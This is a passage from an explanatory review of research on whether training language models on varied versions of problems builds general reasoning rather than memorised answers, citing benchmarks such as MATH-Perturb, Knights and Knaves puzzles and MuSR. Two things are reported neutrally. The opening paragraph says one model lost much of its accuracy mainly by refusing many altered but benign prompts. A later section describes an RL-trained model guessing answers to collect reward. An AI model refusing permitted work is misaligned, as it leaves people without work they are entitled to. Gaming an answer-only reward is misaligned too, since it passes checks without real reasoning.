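By 2026, the best models coped well with many changes to the text alone. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 reversible changes to problems from the AIME competition, such as reversing the order of words, mixing two problems letter by letter, or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompts usually included instructions for undoing the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, but mainly because the model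 refused to process many of the altered prompts. The worst of the open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, lost about half their accuracy.

These changes are far stranger than a paraphrase, so a model can fail because it can't decode the text. A model that does decode it then has to solve the original AIME problem from 2024 or 2025. The answer is also unchanged, and the model may have seen both in training. The test therefore shows that leading models can handle odd formatting, but not whether they would solve a new problem.

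Other recent results are less reassuring but narrower. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that typing errors lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on 100 GSM8K questions from 90% to 70%, even when it reasoned step by step. But GPT-4o was an old model by then. For the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts edited olympiad-style problems without changing the answers, for example by exploiting unstated mathematical conventions. On one problem, the success rate of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 70% to 20%.

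*OpenThoughts* (2025) tested models on six versions of one simple word problem. Models that had learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions still did much better on some versions than on others. On average, however, reasoning models did far better than conventional models, including much larger ones.

On PutnamGAP, the recent open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 12 points in a sample of about 85 problems when only the variable names were replaced with random ones, and 24 points on plan-preserving rewrites, with no adjustment for difficulty.

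### When the old method no longer fits

Every variation in PutnamGAP and *GSM-Symbolic* can be solved by the same method as the original problem. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) also tested what happens when that method stops working. They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and had 12 PhD students write two versions of each. Both versions changed the problem as little as possible and had a new answer, but only one could still be solved by the original method. A second annotator checked every answer, and the team reviewed every problem where o1-mini's answer differed from the answer key.

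| Model | Original problems | Plan-preserving versions | Plan-breaking versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The plan-breaking versions were meant to be harder, so a lower score doesn't prove that a model misapplied the old method. Huang and colleagues therefore read a sample of 20 errors. They attributed about 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions.

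In one original problem, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The probability that the three sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the plan-breaking version, the three present in a particular order, and the first and third presenters must each sit next to the second. Of the 720 ordered choices, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes simplified this to the original condition and answered 1/12. It was right in half of its 20 attempts, and about 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

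Huang and colleagues also showed models the original problem and its solution before asking the new question. This helped nearly all the models on the plan-preserving versions. On the plan-breaking versions, it helped with some problems and misled the models on others, and the net gain for most models was under five points. Huang and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning on a narrow range of problems would also make models worse at plan-breaking ones.

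The plan-preserving versions were still useful for showing when a model relied on recall. MetaMath-13B, an older mathematics model, solved 32% of the originals from MATH's training set but only 7% of their plan-preserving versions.

### Which variations are worth training on

These findings come from testing models on variations. Hao and colleagues leave fine-tuning on their renamings and rewrites to future work, but the results suggest what each kind of variation could teach.

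Surface variations are easy to produce, and the known answer stays valid, which is convenient when a model writes its own variations during training. But a model that has memorised the answer, 50, can get every surface variation of the age problem right without working anything out. These variations are probably most useful for models that still make mistakes because of a question's wording or format.

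New numbers make the memorised answer useless but leave another shortcut. The answer to every problem from the Emil template is 2a + b/2, so a model could learn to apply this formula whenever it recognises the wording. It would then solve every new Emil problem but fail on the savings accounts problem, where the formula gives £500 instead of £680. Changing the setting and the relationships removes this shortcut too. For a fixed number of training problems, many settings with a few sets of numbers each are probably better than one setting with hundreds.

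Plan-breaking variations reward the model for checking whether a method applies. If the same steps solve every problem about Emil's family, training does not penalise the model for using them automatically. Adding the version in which the ages must total 70 would penalise that habit. These variations take the most work to write well. If the edit is too small, the old method may still work, and if it is too large, it is obvious that the problem is different.

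A rewrite that is harder than its seed spoils a comparison between two test scores, but it can be a good training problem if the model solves it some of the time. A wrong answer key does more damage in training, because reinforcement learning would then reward the model for reaching the wrong result and not for correct reasoning. Developers also need a way to check the model's attempts, which limits the rewrites they can use. Of the 1,051 Putnam problems, 803 ask for a proof, so checking an attempt requires a reliable proof grader. The other 248 ask for a calculation, where a program can often compare the final answer with the key.

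## Why varied problems might teach solution steps instead of answers

A model that trains on only one version of the baker's question can get it right by calculating or by storing the answer, 22. Both remove the error, so training doesn't directly favour the calculation. If a program draws new numbers every time, a model that stores answers needs a separate one for each version, while multiplying and subtracting works for all of them. Premise 2, that variation rewards learning the solution steps, therefore depends on one procedure taking up less of the model's capacity than many stored answers.

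### What the training objective rewards

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce its average loss, which is a measure of error. When developers train on variations, they replace each of N seed problems xᵢ with random alterations t(xᵢ). The quantity to minimise is then an average over both the seeds and their alterations:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Eₜ[ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢₜ) ]

Here θ is the model's parameters, f its output, yᵢₜ the correct answer to the altered problem, ℓ the loss on one problem and Eₜ the average over alterations. RLVR also averages over alterations but maximises a reward.

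If the variations change only a question's wording, the correct answer stays the same, and the loss is lowest when the model gives the same output for every wording. This is called invariance. A model can achieve it by memorising the answer, so rewording alone does not rule out memorisation.

If the variations change the numbers in a question, the model's output has to change with them, but the rule for getting from the numbers to the answer must stay the same.

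In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) proved that this averaging reduces variance, which roughly means that what a model learns depends less on which examples happened to be in its training sample. Their proof covers transformations that form a group (they can be combined and undone) and leave the distribution of the data almost unchanged. Swapping names fits that description well, but it is less obvious that turning an age problem into one about savings accounts does.

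The training objective also doesn't rule out memorisation. If the set of variations is fixed, a model that has memorised every answer reaches the same low loss as one that calculates them. Whether a model learns to memorise or calculate depends on how training works in practice.

### Storage against procedure

A large model probably has enough capacity to store the answers. If 1,000 seed problems have 20 variations each, and every answer is a whole number up to 1,000, each answer takes about 10 bits to record and all 20,000 take about 200,000 bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimated that models in the GPT family can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate the answers would fill about 56,000 parameters, and even small language models now have over a billion. The model would also need capacity to tell the questions apart, but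 this would change the conclusion only if it took thousands of times more capacity than storing the answers.

Training may also favour a general procedure because storing answers uses parameters less efficiently. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, studied small networks whose training penalised large parameters. In their account, storing each extra example requires larger parameters, while a general procedure handles new examples without any increase. Above a critical number of examples, the general procedure needs smaller parameters than storage does, and training gradually replaces storage with it. To test this, they took a network that had learned the general procedure and continued training it on far fewer examples. Its accuracy on new examples collapsed.

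Whether a model memorises its training data or learns a general rule also depends on how quickly it can do each. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on division in a number system that wraps around at a prime number, much as hours wrap around at 12. They measured how many passes through the data a model needed to solve examples it had not seen, and how many it needed to memorise an equal amount of random data. Models with enough capacity to memorise the whole training set still learned the general rule immediately if that was quicker. According to their fitted curve, memorising took about 15 passes when the data would fill 2% of a model's capacity, and about 3,600 passes when it would fill 51%. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization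 to generalization*, had similarly found that relative learning speed, rather than limited capacity, explained the switch from memorising to generalising in their small transformer.

This is a problem for premise 2, because larger models memorise the same data faster. A large model might easily memorise a set of variations that would push a small model to learn the procedure. However, the experiments on speed used tiny networks trained from scratch. A large pretrained model may already be able to carry out the procedure and only need to learn when to use it.

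The length of training can also tip the balance. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers on mixtures of related tasks. In one setting, each task was an urn with its own mix of coloured balls, and the model had to predict the next draw from the earlier ones. It could memorise the training urns and work out which one it was seeing, or use a general method that counts the colours drawn so far and works for any urn. The team could predict which strategy a model would follow from an equation of this form:

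log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − C(D)

In this equation, N is the number of training steps and D is the number of tasks. ΔL is how much better memorising predicts the training data than the general method does, and C is how much more complex memorising is. The constants γ and α come from fitting the equation to the models' behaviour. With more tasks, memorising becomes more complex, which favours the general method. With more steps, the first term grows, and the model may eventually switch to memorising. A model can therefore learn the general method first and lose it later, and the time before it loses it grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. In a related setting, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) estimated that a small transformer trained on more than about 7,000 tasks would never switch to memorising.

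Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorised more. If these results carry over to language models, developers should generate fresh variations throughout training and avoid many passes over a fixed set, particularly with large models.

### Knights and Knaves

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) used Knights and Knaves logic puzzles to test how memorising and learning develop together in real language models. Each character in a puzzle is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver has to work out who is which. The researchers wrote a program that generates puzzles with two to eight characters and exactly one solution.

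In one of them, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob's claim would be false if Jacob were a knight and true if Jacob were a knave, and both are impossible. So Oliver is a knight, which means his claim is true and Jacob is a knave.

The program can also alter a puzzle in six ways. Two change the logic, by replacing a character's whole claim or changing one part of it. If Oliver now calls Jacob a knight, for example, the first step of the solution still works, but Jacob turns out to be a knight too. These two changes produce plan-preserving variations with new answers. The other four change the presentation, by using unusual names, using labels such as "saint" and "sinner", reordering the claims, or swapping the labels so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

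The team used these alterations to define a memorisation score:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of correctly solved puzzles that the model still solves after an alteration. Suppose a model solves 900 of its 1,000 training puzzles, but only 540 of those 900 after they are altered. Its accuracy is 0.9, its consistency ratio is 0.6, and its memorisation score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36, meaning it solves 36% of the puzzles only in their original form. Some failures on the altered puzzles could be random slips, so the score is more informative when compared with the same model's score on new puzzles.

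Xie, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, usually on 1,000 puzzles of a single size. They trained some versions on worked solutions and others on answers alone. Both models memorised heavily. Their scores reached about 0.5 on the eight-character training puzzles and were generally lower on puzzles they hadn't seen. Changing the logic exposed more memorisation than most changes in presentation did, as one would expect if the models had stored answers they could still recall after rewording.

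But accuracy on new puzzles also rose during the same training. The two results are compatible because the memorisation score can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose that early in training a model solves 300 of its 1,000 puzzles and fails 60% of those after an alteration, which gives a score of 0.18 (0.3 × 0.6). Later it solves 900 and fails 40%, which gives 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4). The score doubles, but the number of puzzles solved in both forms rises from 120 to 540. As the real models' scores rose, they too failed a smaller share of their solved puzzles after an alteration.

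Training on answers alone worked surprisingly well. After GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000 eight-character puzzles without worked solutions, it solved 52% of new ones, up from almost none. An eight-character puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing would succeed about 0.4% of the time. There are around 10²⁴ puzzles of that size, far too many for the training set to have covered the new ones. The model also solved about 90% of new puzzles with four or five characters. It had apparently learned something general about how claims constrain each other, although the team left open whether this was a full method or a set of shortcuts that work on some puzzles.

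Two further tests are harder to interpret. Llama3-8B improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, and the team suggests that it learned from the parts that were right. But their procedure made an average of three identities wrong in a five-character puzzle, so some of the gain may have come from learning the answer format. GPT-4o-mini did not improve under the same conditions. The team also trained a simple classifier on the fine-tuned Llama model's internal activity to tell true conclusions from false ones. It was almost perfectly accurate, but they tested it on the same 400 statements they had used to train it.

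Xie, Huang and colleagues used the altered puzzles only for testing, so they didn't find out whether training on several variations of each puzzle reduces memorisation. But their training puzzles all came from one generator and share one solution method, which makes them similar to a large family of variations. The results show that a model can learn a procedure from such a family even when training includes only the answers, and that it can do so while still memorising many of those answers.

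### Trial and error compared with imitation

Fine-tuning on worked solutions trains a model to reproduce particular text, so the model can memorise the solution as well as the answer. In RLVR, the model writes new attempts each time and the reward depends on the result, so there is no fixed text to copy. RLVR might therefore lead to less memorisation on the same problems.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods on Knights and Knaves puzzles, using a seven-billion-parameter model. For imitation, they sampled solutions from the original model, kept the shortest correct one for each puzzle, and fine-tuned the model on these. They then plotted accuracy on new puzzles against the memorisation score, for which they altered training puzzles by changing one claim or reordering the claims. Imitation raised accuracy slightly, while the memorisation score rose rapidly.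 RLVR raised accuracy much more, and the memorisation score rose only a little or fell.

The RLVR model trained on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven characters. Its average accuracy across puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On eight-character puzzles, which it had not trained on, accuracy rose from 1% to 67%.

The comparison favours RLVR, but it doesn't isolate the effect of copying text. The original model solved 40% of three-character puzzles and only 2% of seven-character puzzles, so the filtered solutions probably came disproportionately from easy puzzles. Choosing the shortest solutions may also have removed useful checking and backtracking. RLVR could use harder puzzles as the model improved. A fairer test would train the imitation model on correct solutions to the same range of puzzles, with a different solution at each pass. Xie, Gao and colleagues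 caution that their dataset was small and that the findings may not extend to real mathematics or programming.

RLVR doesn't reward solution steps directly either. A model that guesses the answer to a three-character puzzle is right one time in eight, and a program that checks only the answer will reward those correct guesses. Early in the project, the model sometimes skipped its reasoning or guessed repeatedly, so the team added a second reward for laying out the reasoning and answer in the required format. Changing a problem's numbers or claims makes a memorised answer useless, but it doesn't prevent lucky guesses, which are common when there are few possible answers.

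### What models draw on when they reason

If models learn reusable procedures, the training texts that help with one problem should also help with others that need the same steps. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this pattern in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if a given document were removed from its training data. Retraining a model without each document in turn would measure the change exactly but take far too much computation.

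For each model, they ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple maths problems that involved solving linear equations, finding the slope of a line between two points, or doing two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question's answer.

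| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 documents | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The answers to some reasoning steps appeared in the five million documents, but the documents containing them had little influence. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For the slope questions, they included formulas and computer code for finding a slope. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many slope questions with different numbers, whereas for factual questions the models mostly drew on a different set of documents for each one.

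This fits premise 2, since examples with different numbers seem to have taught the models a method. But the evidence is indirect. The sample held only 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the pretraining data, so it may have missed the documents that most influenced the models' reasoning. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so relevant. They also acknowledge that models can memorise test problems that appear often enough in their training data.

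The shared influence was mostly limited to questions of the same type. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others, but its influence on slope questions did not generally predict its influence on arithmetic questions. Variations of slope problems might therefore teach a model to find slopes without improving its reasoning more widely.

*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence of a broader benefit. It found that training models on abstract, rule-based data before the usual language, code or mathematics improved the later training. The abstract data contained no facts or stories to memorise, so the benefit probably came from learning to manipulate information. But the models saw this data early in pretraining, and variations of benchmark problems would normally be introduced much later.

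### More seeds or more variations

Variations of one seed share its method and often its setting, so they are not independent examples. The formula for clustered samples, applied earlier to related test questions, also applies roughly to training. The table shows the effective number of independent problems it gives, using an invented correlation of 0.5 between variations of the same seed.

| Seeds | Variations of each | Total problems | Effective number |
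|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,905 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 1,990 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 20,000 | 3,636 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 8,000 |

With 1,000 seeds, the effective number of problems can't exceed 2,000, the number of seeds divided by the correlation, however many variations are made. Making ten times as many variations adds only 85 effective problems, while doubling the number of seeds and halving the number of variations per seed adds over 1,700.

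This is only an analogy from sampling theory. The formula describes how precisely correlated measurements estimate an average, but training does not estimate an average. Taken literally, the formula implies that an unlimited supply of sorting exercises is worth only two independent problems, although a model can learn far more about sorting from that supply than from two exercises. It also leaves out the main benefit of variations, which is that related problems with different answers make it less useful for a model to memorise answers.

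Experiments support the broader point that variety matters. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, built 400 problem generators, each of which produces unlimited exercises of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku. They trained each of four models with 1, 4, 16 or 256 generators, with all else equal, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 other generators. Every model did better on the test problems when it had trained with more generators, so unlimited problems of one kind did not make up for a lack of variety. However, some of the gain may come from similarity between the training and test problems, because the same team built all the generators and a larger training collection is more likely to include one that resembles a test generator.

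*DIVE* (2026) found a similar pattern when training models to use software tools. It compared two ways of changing a training set of 12,000 examples from one domain. One spread the same number of examples over four domains, and the other increased the number of examples of the same kind to 48,000. The extra examples didn't make up for the missing variety, and at larger scale they widened the gap on most tests with unfamiliar tools.

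In a much smaller experiment, however, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found little benefit from using more distinct problems. It compared training sets of 50 examples made from 10 problems with five solutions each, 25 problems with two each, or 50 problems with one each, and the resulting models performed about equally well. With so few examples, training probably taught the models to write out their reasoning more fully, which they can learn from 10 problems as well as from 50. The result is weaker evidence about learning new methods, where each seed may contribute something different.

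The way developers produce variations also affects how alike they are. *Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) made 10 variations of each of 100 seed problems and measured the distance between their embeddings. The average distance was 0.07 when a model rewrote the word problems directly and 0.37 when it worked from symbolic versions. The direct rewrites usually kept the characters, objects and story but changed the mathematical operations. Useful plan-breaking variations also look like their seeds, so a small distance doesn't make a variation worthless for training.

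Developers can also vary the solutions. In *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), models learned from critiques of 100 attempts at a single problem. Their average score on mathematics tests was 42.2 when the attempts came from ten different models, compared with 38.7 and 37.6 when they all came from one model.

Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, found that varied solutions had a benefit that appeared only later. Sheikh trained three versions of a nine-billion-parameter model on the model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems, for the same number of steps. One version was trained on 579 solutions, each repeated about eight times. Another was trained on the same 579 problems, repeated as often but with a different solution each time. The last was trained on 4,480 problems, once each. All three then solved about 95%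 of new problems.

Sheikh next trained each version on everyday instructions unrelated to mathematics. Accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.0% in the version trained on repeated solutions, while the other two stayed at about 95%. The repeated text therefore caused the damage in this case, and the small number of problems was harmless. Five further steps of reasoning training restored nearly all the lost accuracy.

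These models could already solve most of the problems before the experiment began. When Sheikh taught a model an artificial skill that it lacked, repeating solutions mainly slowed its learning, and the version trained on new solutions lost the most of that skill in later training. New solutions to familiar problems may help a model keep a method it already has, but they can't be relied on to preserve a newly learned one.

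## How far the gains reach after supervised fine-tuning

Premise 3 is that the steps a model learns from variations carry over to other problems. A model can learn a procedure and still fail to use it elsewhere. The most direct test is to fine-tune a model on variations of some problems, then try it on increasingly different ones. Spiesberger and colleagues did this with murder mysteries, logic puzzles and Python exercises, and got a different result for each.

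The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model without special training in long reasoning. They used LoRA, which saves compute by keeping the model's own parameters fixed and training a small number of added ones. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote step-by-step solutions for Olmo to imitate. After training on duplicates of the seen half of each benchmark, Olmo had eight attempts at each test question.

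This kind of training gives a model practice at a type of problem and examples of a stronger model's reasoning, either of which could raise its score.

### Murder mysteries

Each MuSR mystery is a long story that a language model writes from a logic tree, which records the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, along with some suspicious facts. Spiesberger and colleagues made three kinds of semantic duplicate, all with the same answer as the original. The closest to the original was a new story written from the same tree. The next also changed one suspicious fact, and the most distant replaced every fact about the innocent suspect.

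Before fine-tuning, Olmo solved 66% of the mysteries. Afterwards it solved about 86–88% of both seen and unseen mysteries, and the type of duplicate used in training made almost no difference. Even exact duplicates gave 87.9% on seen mysteries and 87.3% on unseen ones. Recall can't explain the gain, because it was about as large on mysteries the model hadn't trained on. Olmo seems to have learned a general way of solving these mysteries, although they are so alike that this is a modest achievement.

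Olmo probably picked up the method from its teacher. In further runs, it reached 86–87% when trained on solutions by Opus, which solves 91.6% of the mysteries itself, and 81–83% when trained on solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which solves 84.0%. Both times it scored a few points below its teacher.

The gain didn't show up on True Detective, where Olmo still scored 28–30%, close to guessing. Each score had a standard error of about three points, so the test could easily have missed a gain of five points. Olmo's scores on six general benchmarks, including tests of science and common sense, also barely changed.

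The team also fine-tuned Olmo on the texts in its own training data whose embeddings were closest to MuSR's. It still scored 65–69% on the mysteries, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain. But even these texts weren't very close to MuSR, and the team found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery among them. Training on Opus's solutions to other kinds of detective story would be more informative. If that also raised the MuSR score, the steps would be more general than the True Detective result suggests.

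### Logic puzzles

In a ZebraLogic puzzle, the solver uses clues to work out a full arrangement, such as who lives in which house and what each person drinks. The team made duplicates by paraphrasing the puzzle, shuffling the clues, or replacing its categories, so that colours might become shapes and "red" might become "square". The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Olmo solved after training on duplicates of 500 of them.

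| Training data | Seen items | Unseen items |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 |
| Paraphrased | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled and substituted | 36.0 | 36.8 |
| Shuffled and paraphrased | 38.0 | 36.0 |
| Shuffled, substituted and paraphrased | 28.0 | 28.4 |

Exact duplicates helped, but most semantic duplicates made no clear difference, and combining all three changes did harm. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that each change moved both the puzzles and Opus's solutions further from the style of the test, and that all three together moved them too far. Fine-tuning on the most similar texts in Olmo's training data, many of which were much easier puzzles, did even more harm, lowering accuracy to 22.9%. Some of the harm may therefore come from training this model on any solutions that don't suit the test.

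Grid puzzles may also be harder to learn by imitation, because each new set of clues needs its own chain of deductions, whereas a murder mystery needs the same few checks every time. Imitation also did little to improve accuracy in the Knights and Knaves experiments by Xie, Gao and colleagues.

These results provide little evidence about transfer. The control, ARC-Challenge, stayed at about 50%, but it consists of science questions, and training produced hardly any gain that could transfer. Olmo's earlier training had also included about half of the ZebraLogic test, which may have raised its starting score and left less to gain from the duplicates.

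### Python exercises

The results for MBPP are the most encouraging for premise 3. Olmo trained on duplicates of 210 exercises, with HumanEval as the control.

| Training data | Seen items | Unseen items | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that were not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

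Exact duplicates mainly improved performance on the exercises Olmo had trained on, as one would expect if it had memorised their solutions. Semantic duplicates helped less on those exercises but more on unseen ones, and raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points, as supporters of training on variations would hope.

One likely reason is that these duplicates varied the solutions as well as the questions. Opus wrote several programs for each exercise, and each had to pass the tests, differ in structure from the earlier programs, and include a comment explaining each step. To flatten a list that contains other lists, for example, one program might keep a stack of unfinished lists while another calls itself on every inner list. A model that practises both learns more about programming than one that memorises a single answer. If this explanation is right, the gains came partly from the varied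 and well-explained solutions, and rewording the questions alone might not have helped as much.

HumanEval also resembles MBPP much more closely than the other controls resemble their benchmarks. Both consist largely of short functions, many of which count, filter or sort the items in a list. Some MBPP exercises may therefore be close to variations of HumanEval problems, in which case part of the gain is not transfer in the strict sense. And Olmo started at 55% on HumanEval, so its score had room to rise.

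The size of the gain is uncertain. If we treat the two HumanEval scores as independent, they differ by a little over two standard errors, while the gain on unseen MBPP exercises is only about 1.5 standard errors. The study also reports more than a dozen control scores, so one jump of this size could be partly luck. Comparing the results exercise by exercise would measure the gain more precisely. Olmo's earlier training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP exercise, so fine-tuning may have brought out skills the model already had.

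The use of LoRA adds some doubt about all three benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that its limits apply equally to every type of duplicate, so their comparisons remain valid. This is convincing for comparisons between exact and semantic duplicates, but less so for the comparison between unseen items and controls. A small adjustment to a model might be enough to learn how one benchmark works but not to learn a broader skill.

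### A smaller share of duplicates

In these experiments Olmo trained almost entirely on duplicates, whereas a real training set would contain only a few among many other examples. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore took 10,000 examples from Olmo 3's ordinary fine-tuning data and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 seen mysteries. One run used semantic duplicates, another used exact copies, and a clean run used neither. They repeated this with three models that had not yet been fine-tuned. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after ten passes through the data.

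| Model | Items | Clean | Semantic duplicates | Exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| | Unseen | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| | Unseen | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| | Unseen | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

Semantic duplicates raised accuracy on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models. The result for Olmo is the least secure. After five passes, its clean run scored 57.4% on unseen mysteries and its run with semantic duplicates scored 56.5%. The clean run then fell to 51.0%, barely better than choosing between the two suspects at random. Compared with the clean run's earlier 57.4%, the gain from duplicates is only five points.

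The results for exact copies cast doubt on premise 2. The two Qwen models trained on exact copies memorised almost every seen mystery, yet they did about as well on unseen ones as the models trained on semantic duplicates. The wider gain therefore did not need variation in the mysteries. Each copy came with a worked solution, so the models could learn how to solve such mysteries while memorising the answers. In Olmo, exact copies brought no gain on unseen items, which seems more favourable to variation, but the difference between exact and semantic duplicates was not statistically significant.

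There was also a hint of transfer. Qwen3 improved modestly on True Detective after training on semantic duplicates, while Olmo stayed near chance.

The team chose four duplicates of each item per 10,000 examples because they estimated that rate for MBPP exercises in Olmo's data. They found no natural duplicates of MuSR there, so the rate is plausible for common programming exercises but high for murder mysteries. Because the team duplicated all 125 seen mysteries at once, MuSR made up 5% of the training set.

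### Choosing harder variations

Developers can also choose which variations to train on. In *LPDS* ("logic-preserving difficulty scaling"), Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) looked for the versions of a problem that are hardest for a given model. In one of the *GSM-Symbolic* templates they used, a cook peels and then sautés some food. If she peels 6 shrimps a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. If she peels 12 onions a minute and sautés 45 in 17 minutes, the same steps give 180/12 + (180/45) × 17 = 83 minutes for 180 onions. Both versions are plan-preserving, but a model may get only one of them right.

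To score the difficulty of a version, they had the model answer it and recorded the model's average internal activity, h, while it wrote the response. They compared this with its activity during up to 200 correct responses to other versions from the same template:

difficulty = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activity for the correct responses and Σ describes how it varies among them. The score is high when the model's activity is unlike its activity for correct responses. To find difficult versions, a program then changed one name or number at a time, kept the 16 highest-scoring versions, and repeated this for 15 rounds. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy was 9.0 points lower on the versions the program tried than on the original GSM8K questions, compared with 2.2 points lower on randomly chosen versions.

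For the training experiment, Mondorf and colleagues collected 8,694 versions that Llama-3.1-8B had answered wrongly and divided them into thirds by difficulty. They fine-tuned the model on each third separately and on mixtures, using the worked solutions from the templates. The table shows the percentage it then got right. The hardest test versions are all ones the model originally failed, so its score on them starts at zero.

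| Training set | All test versions | Hardest test versions | 100 original questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 0 | 86 |
| Easiest third | 72.9 | 36.8 | 79 |
| Middle third | 81.1 | 53.4 | 88 |
| Hardest third | 83.0 | 85.7 | 86 |
| 20% easy, 30% middle, 50% hard | 88.2 | 83.5 | 91 |
| Random mixture | 86.2 | 72.9 | 88 |

Training on hard versions helped more than training on easy ones, but a random mixture was better overall than either. The best of several mixtures the team tried beat the random one by only two points, or about 20 of the 990 test versions, so the evidence for including some hard versions is stronger than the evidence for any exact mixture. Results on financial problems were similar, with accuracy rising from 54.4% to 64.6% with the hardest third, 69.9% with a random mixture and 72.1% with the best mixture.

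The test versions came from the same templates as the training versions. After training on an average of about 29 versions of each template, a model could have learned a separate formula for each one, the same shortcut that the Emil template allows. The experiment shows that the model became more robust to new names and numbers in problems it already knew. Before training, it scored 17 points lower on the test versions than on the original questions, and the best mixture reduced this gap to three points. None of the tests used problems from outside the templates, so we can't tell from this experiment whether anything transferred.

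Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, used a language model to choose how to change each question. In their system, MASTER, one model rewrites a question and another checks whether the meaning is unchanged and whether the model under test now answers wrongly. If it still answers correctly, the rewriter uses this feedback to try again. MASTER makes up to 15 attempts per question and counts a failure if any of them misleads the model. LLaMA-3-8B failed on 64% of the GSM8K questions it had originally answered correctly.

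The team then ran MASTER on GSM8K's training questions and fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,678 of the resulting rewrites, paired with correct solutions from a larger model. LLaMA's failure rate fell to 50.7%. Preference tuning on the same material lowered it only to 59.7%.

A failure rate based on 15 attempts makes a model look very fragile. If each rewrite had the same independent chance of misleading it, a 64% failure rate would correspond to about 6.6% per rewrite, because 1 − 0.934¹⁵ ≈ 0.64. The rate after fine-tuning would correspond to about 4.6%. The chances aren't really independent, since the rewriter learns from its earlier attempts, so these figures only indicate the scale.

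Hou and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original model. Some of the improvement may have come from imitating the larger model's solutions, and training on its solutions to the original GSM8K questions could have helped just as much. They also tested the fine-tuned model only on more MASTER rewrites of GSM8K questions, so the improvement is again evidence of robustness, not transfer.

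### From GSM8K to MATH and back

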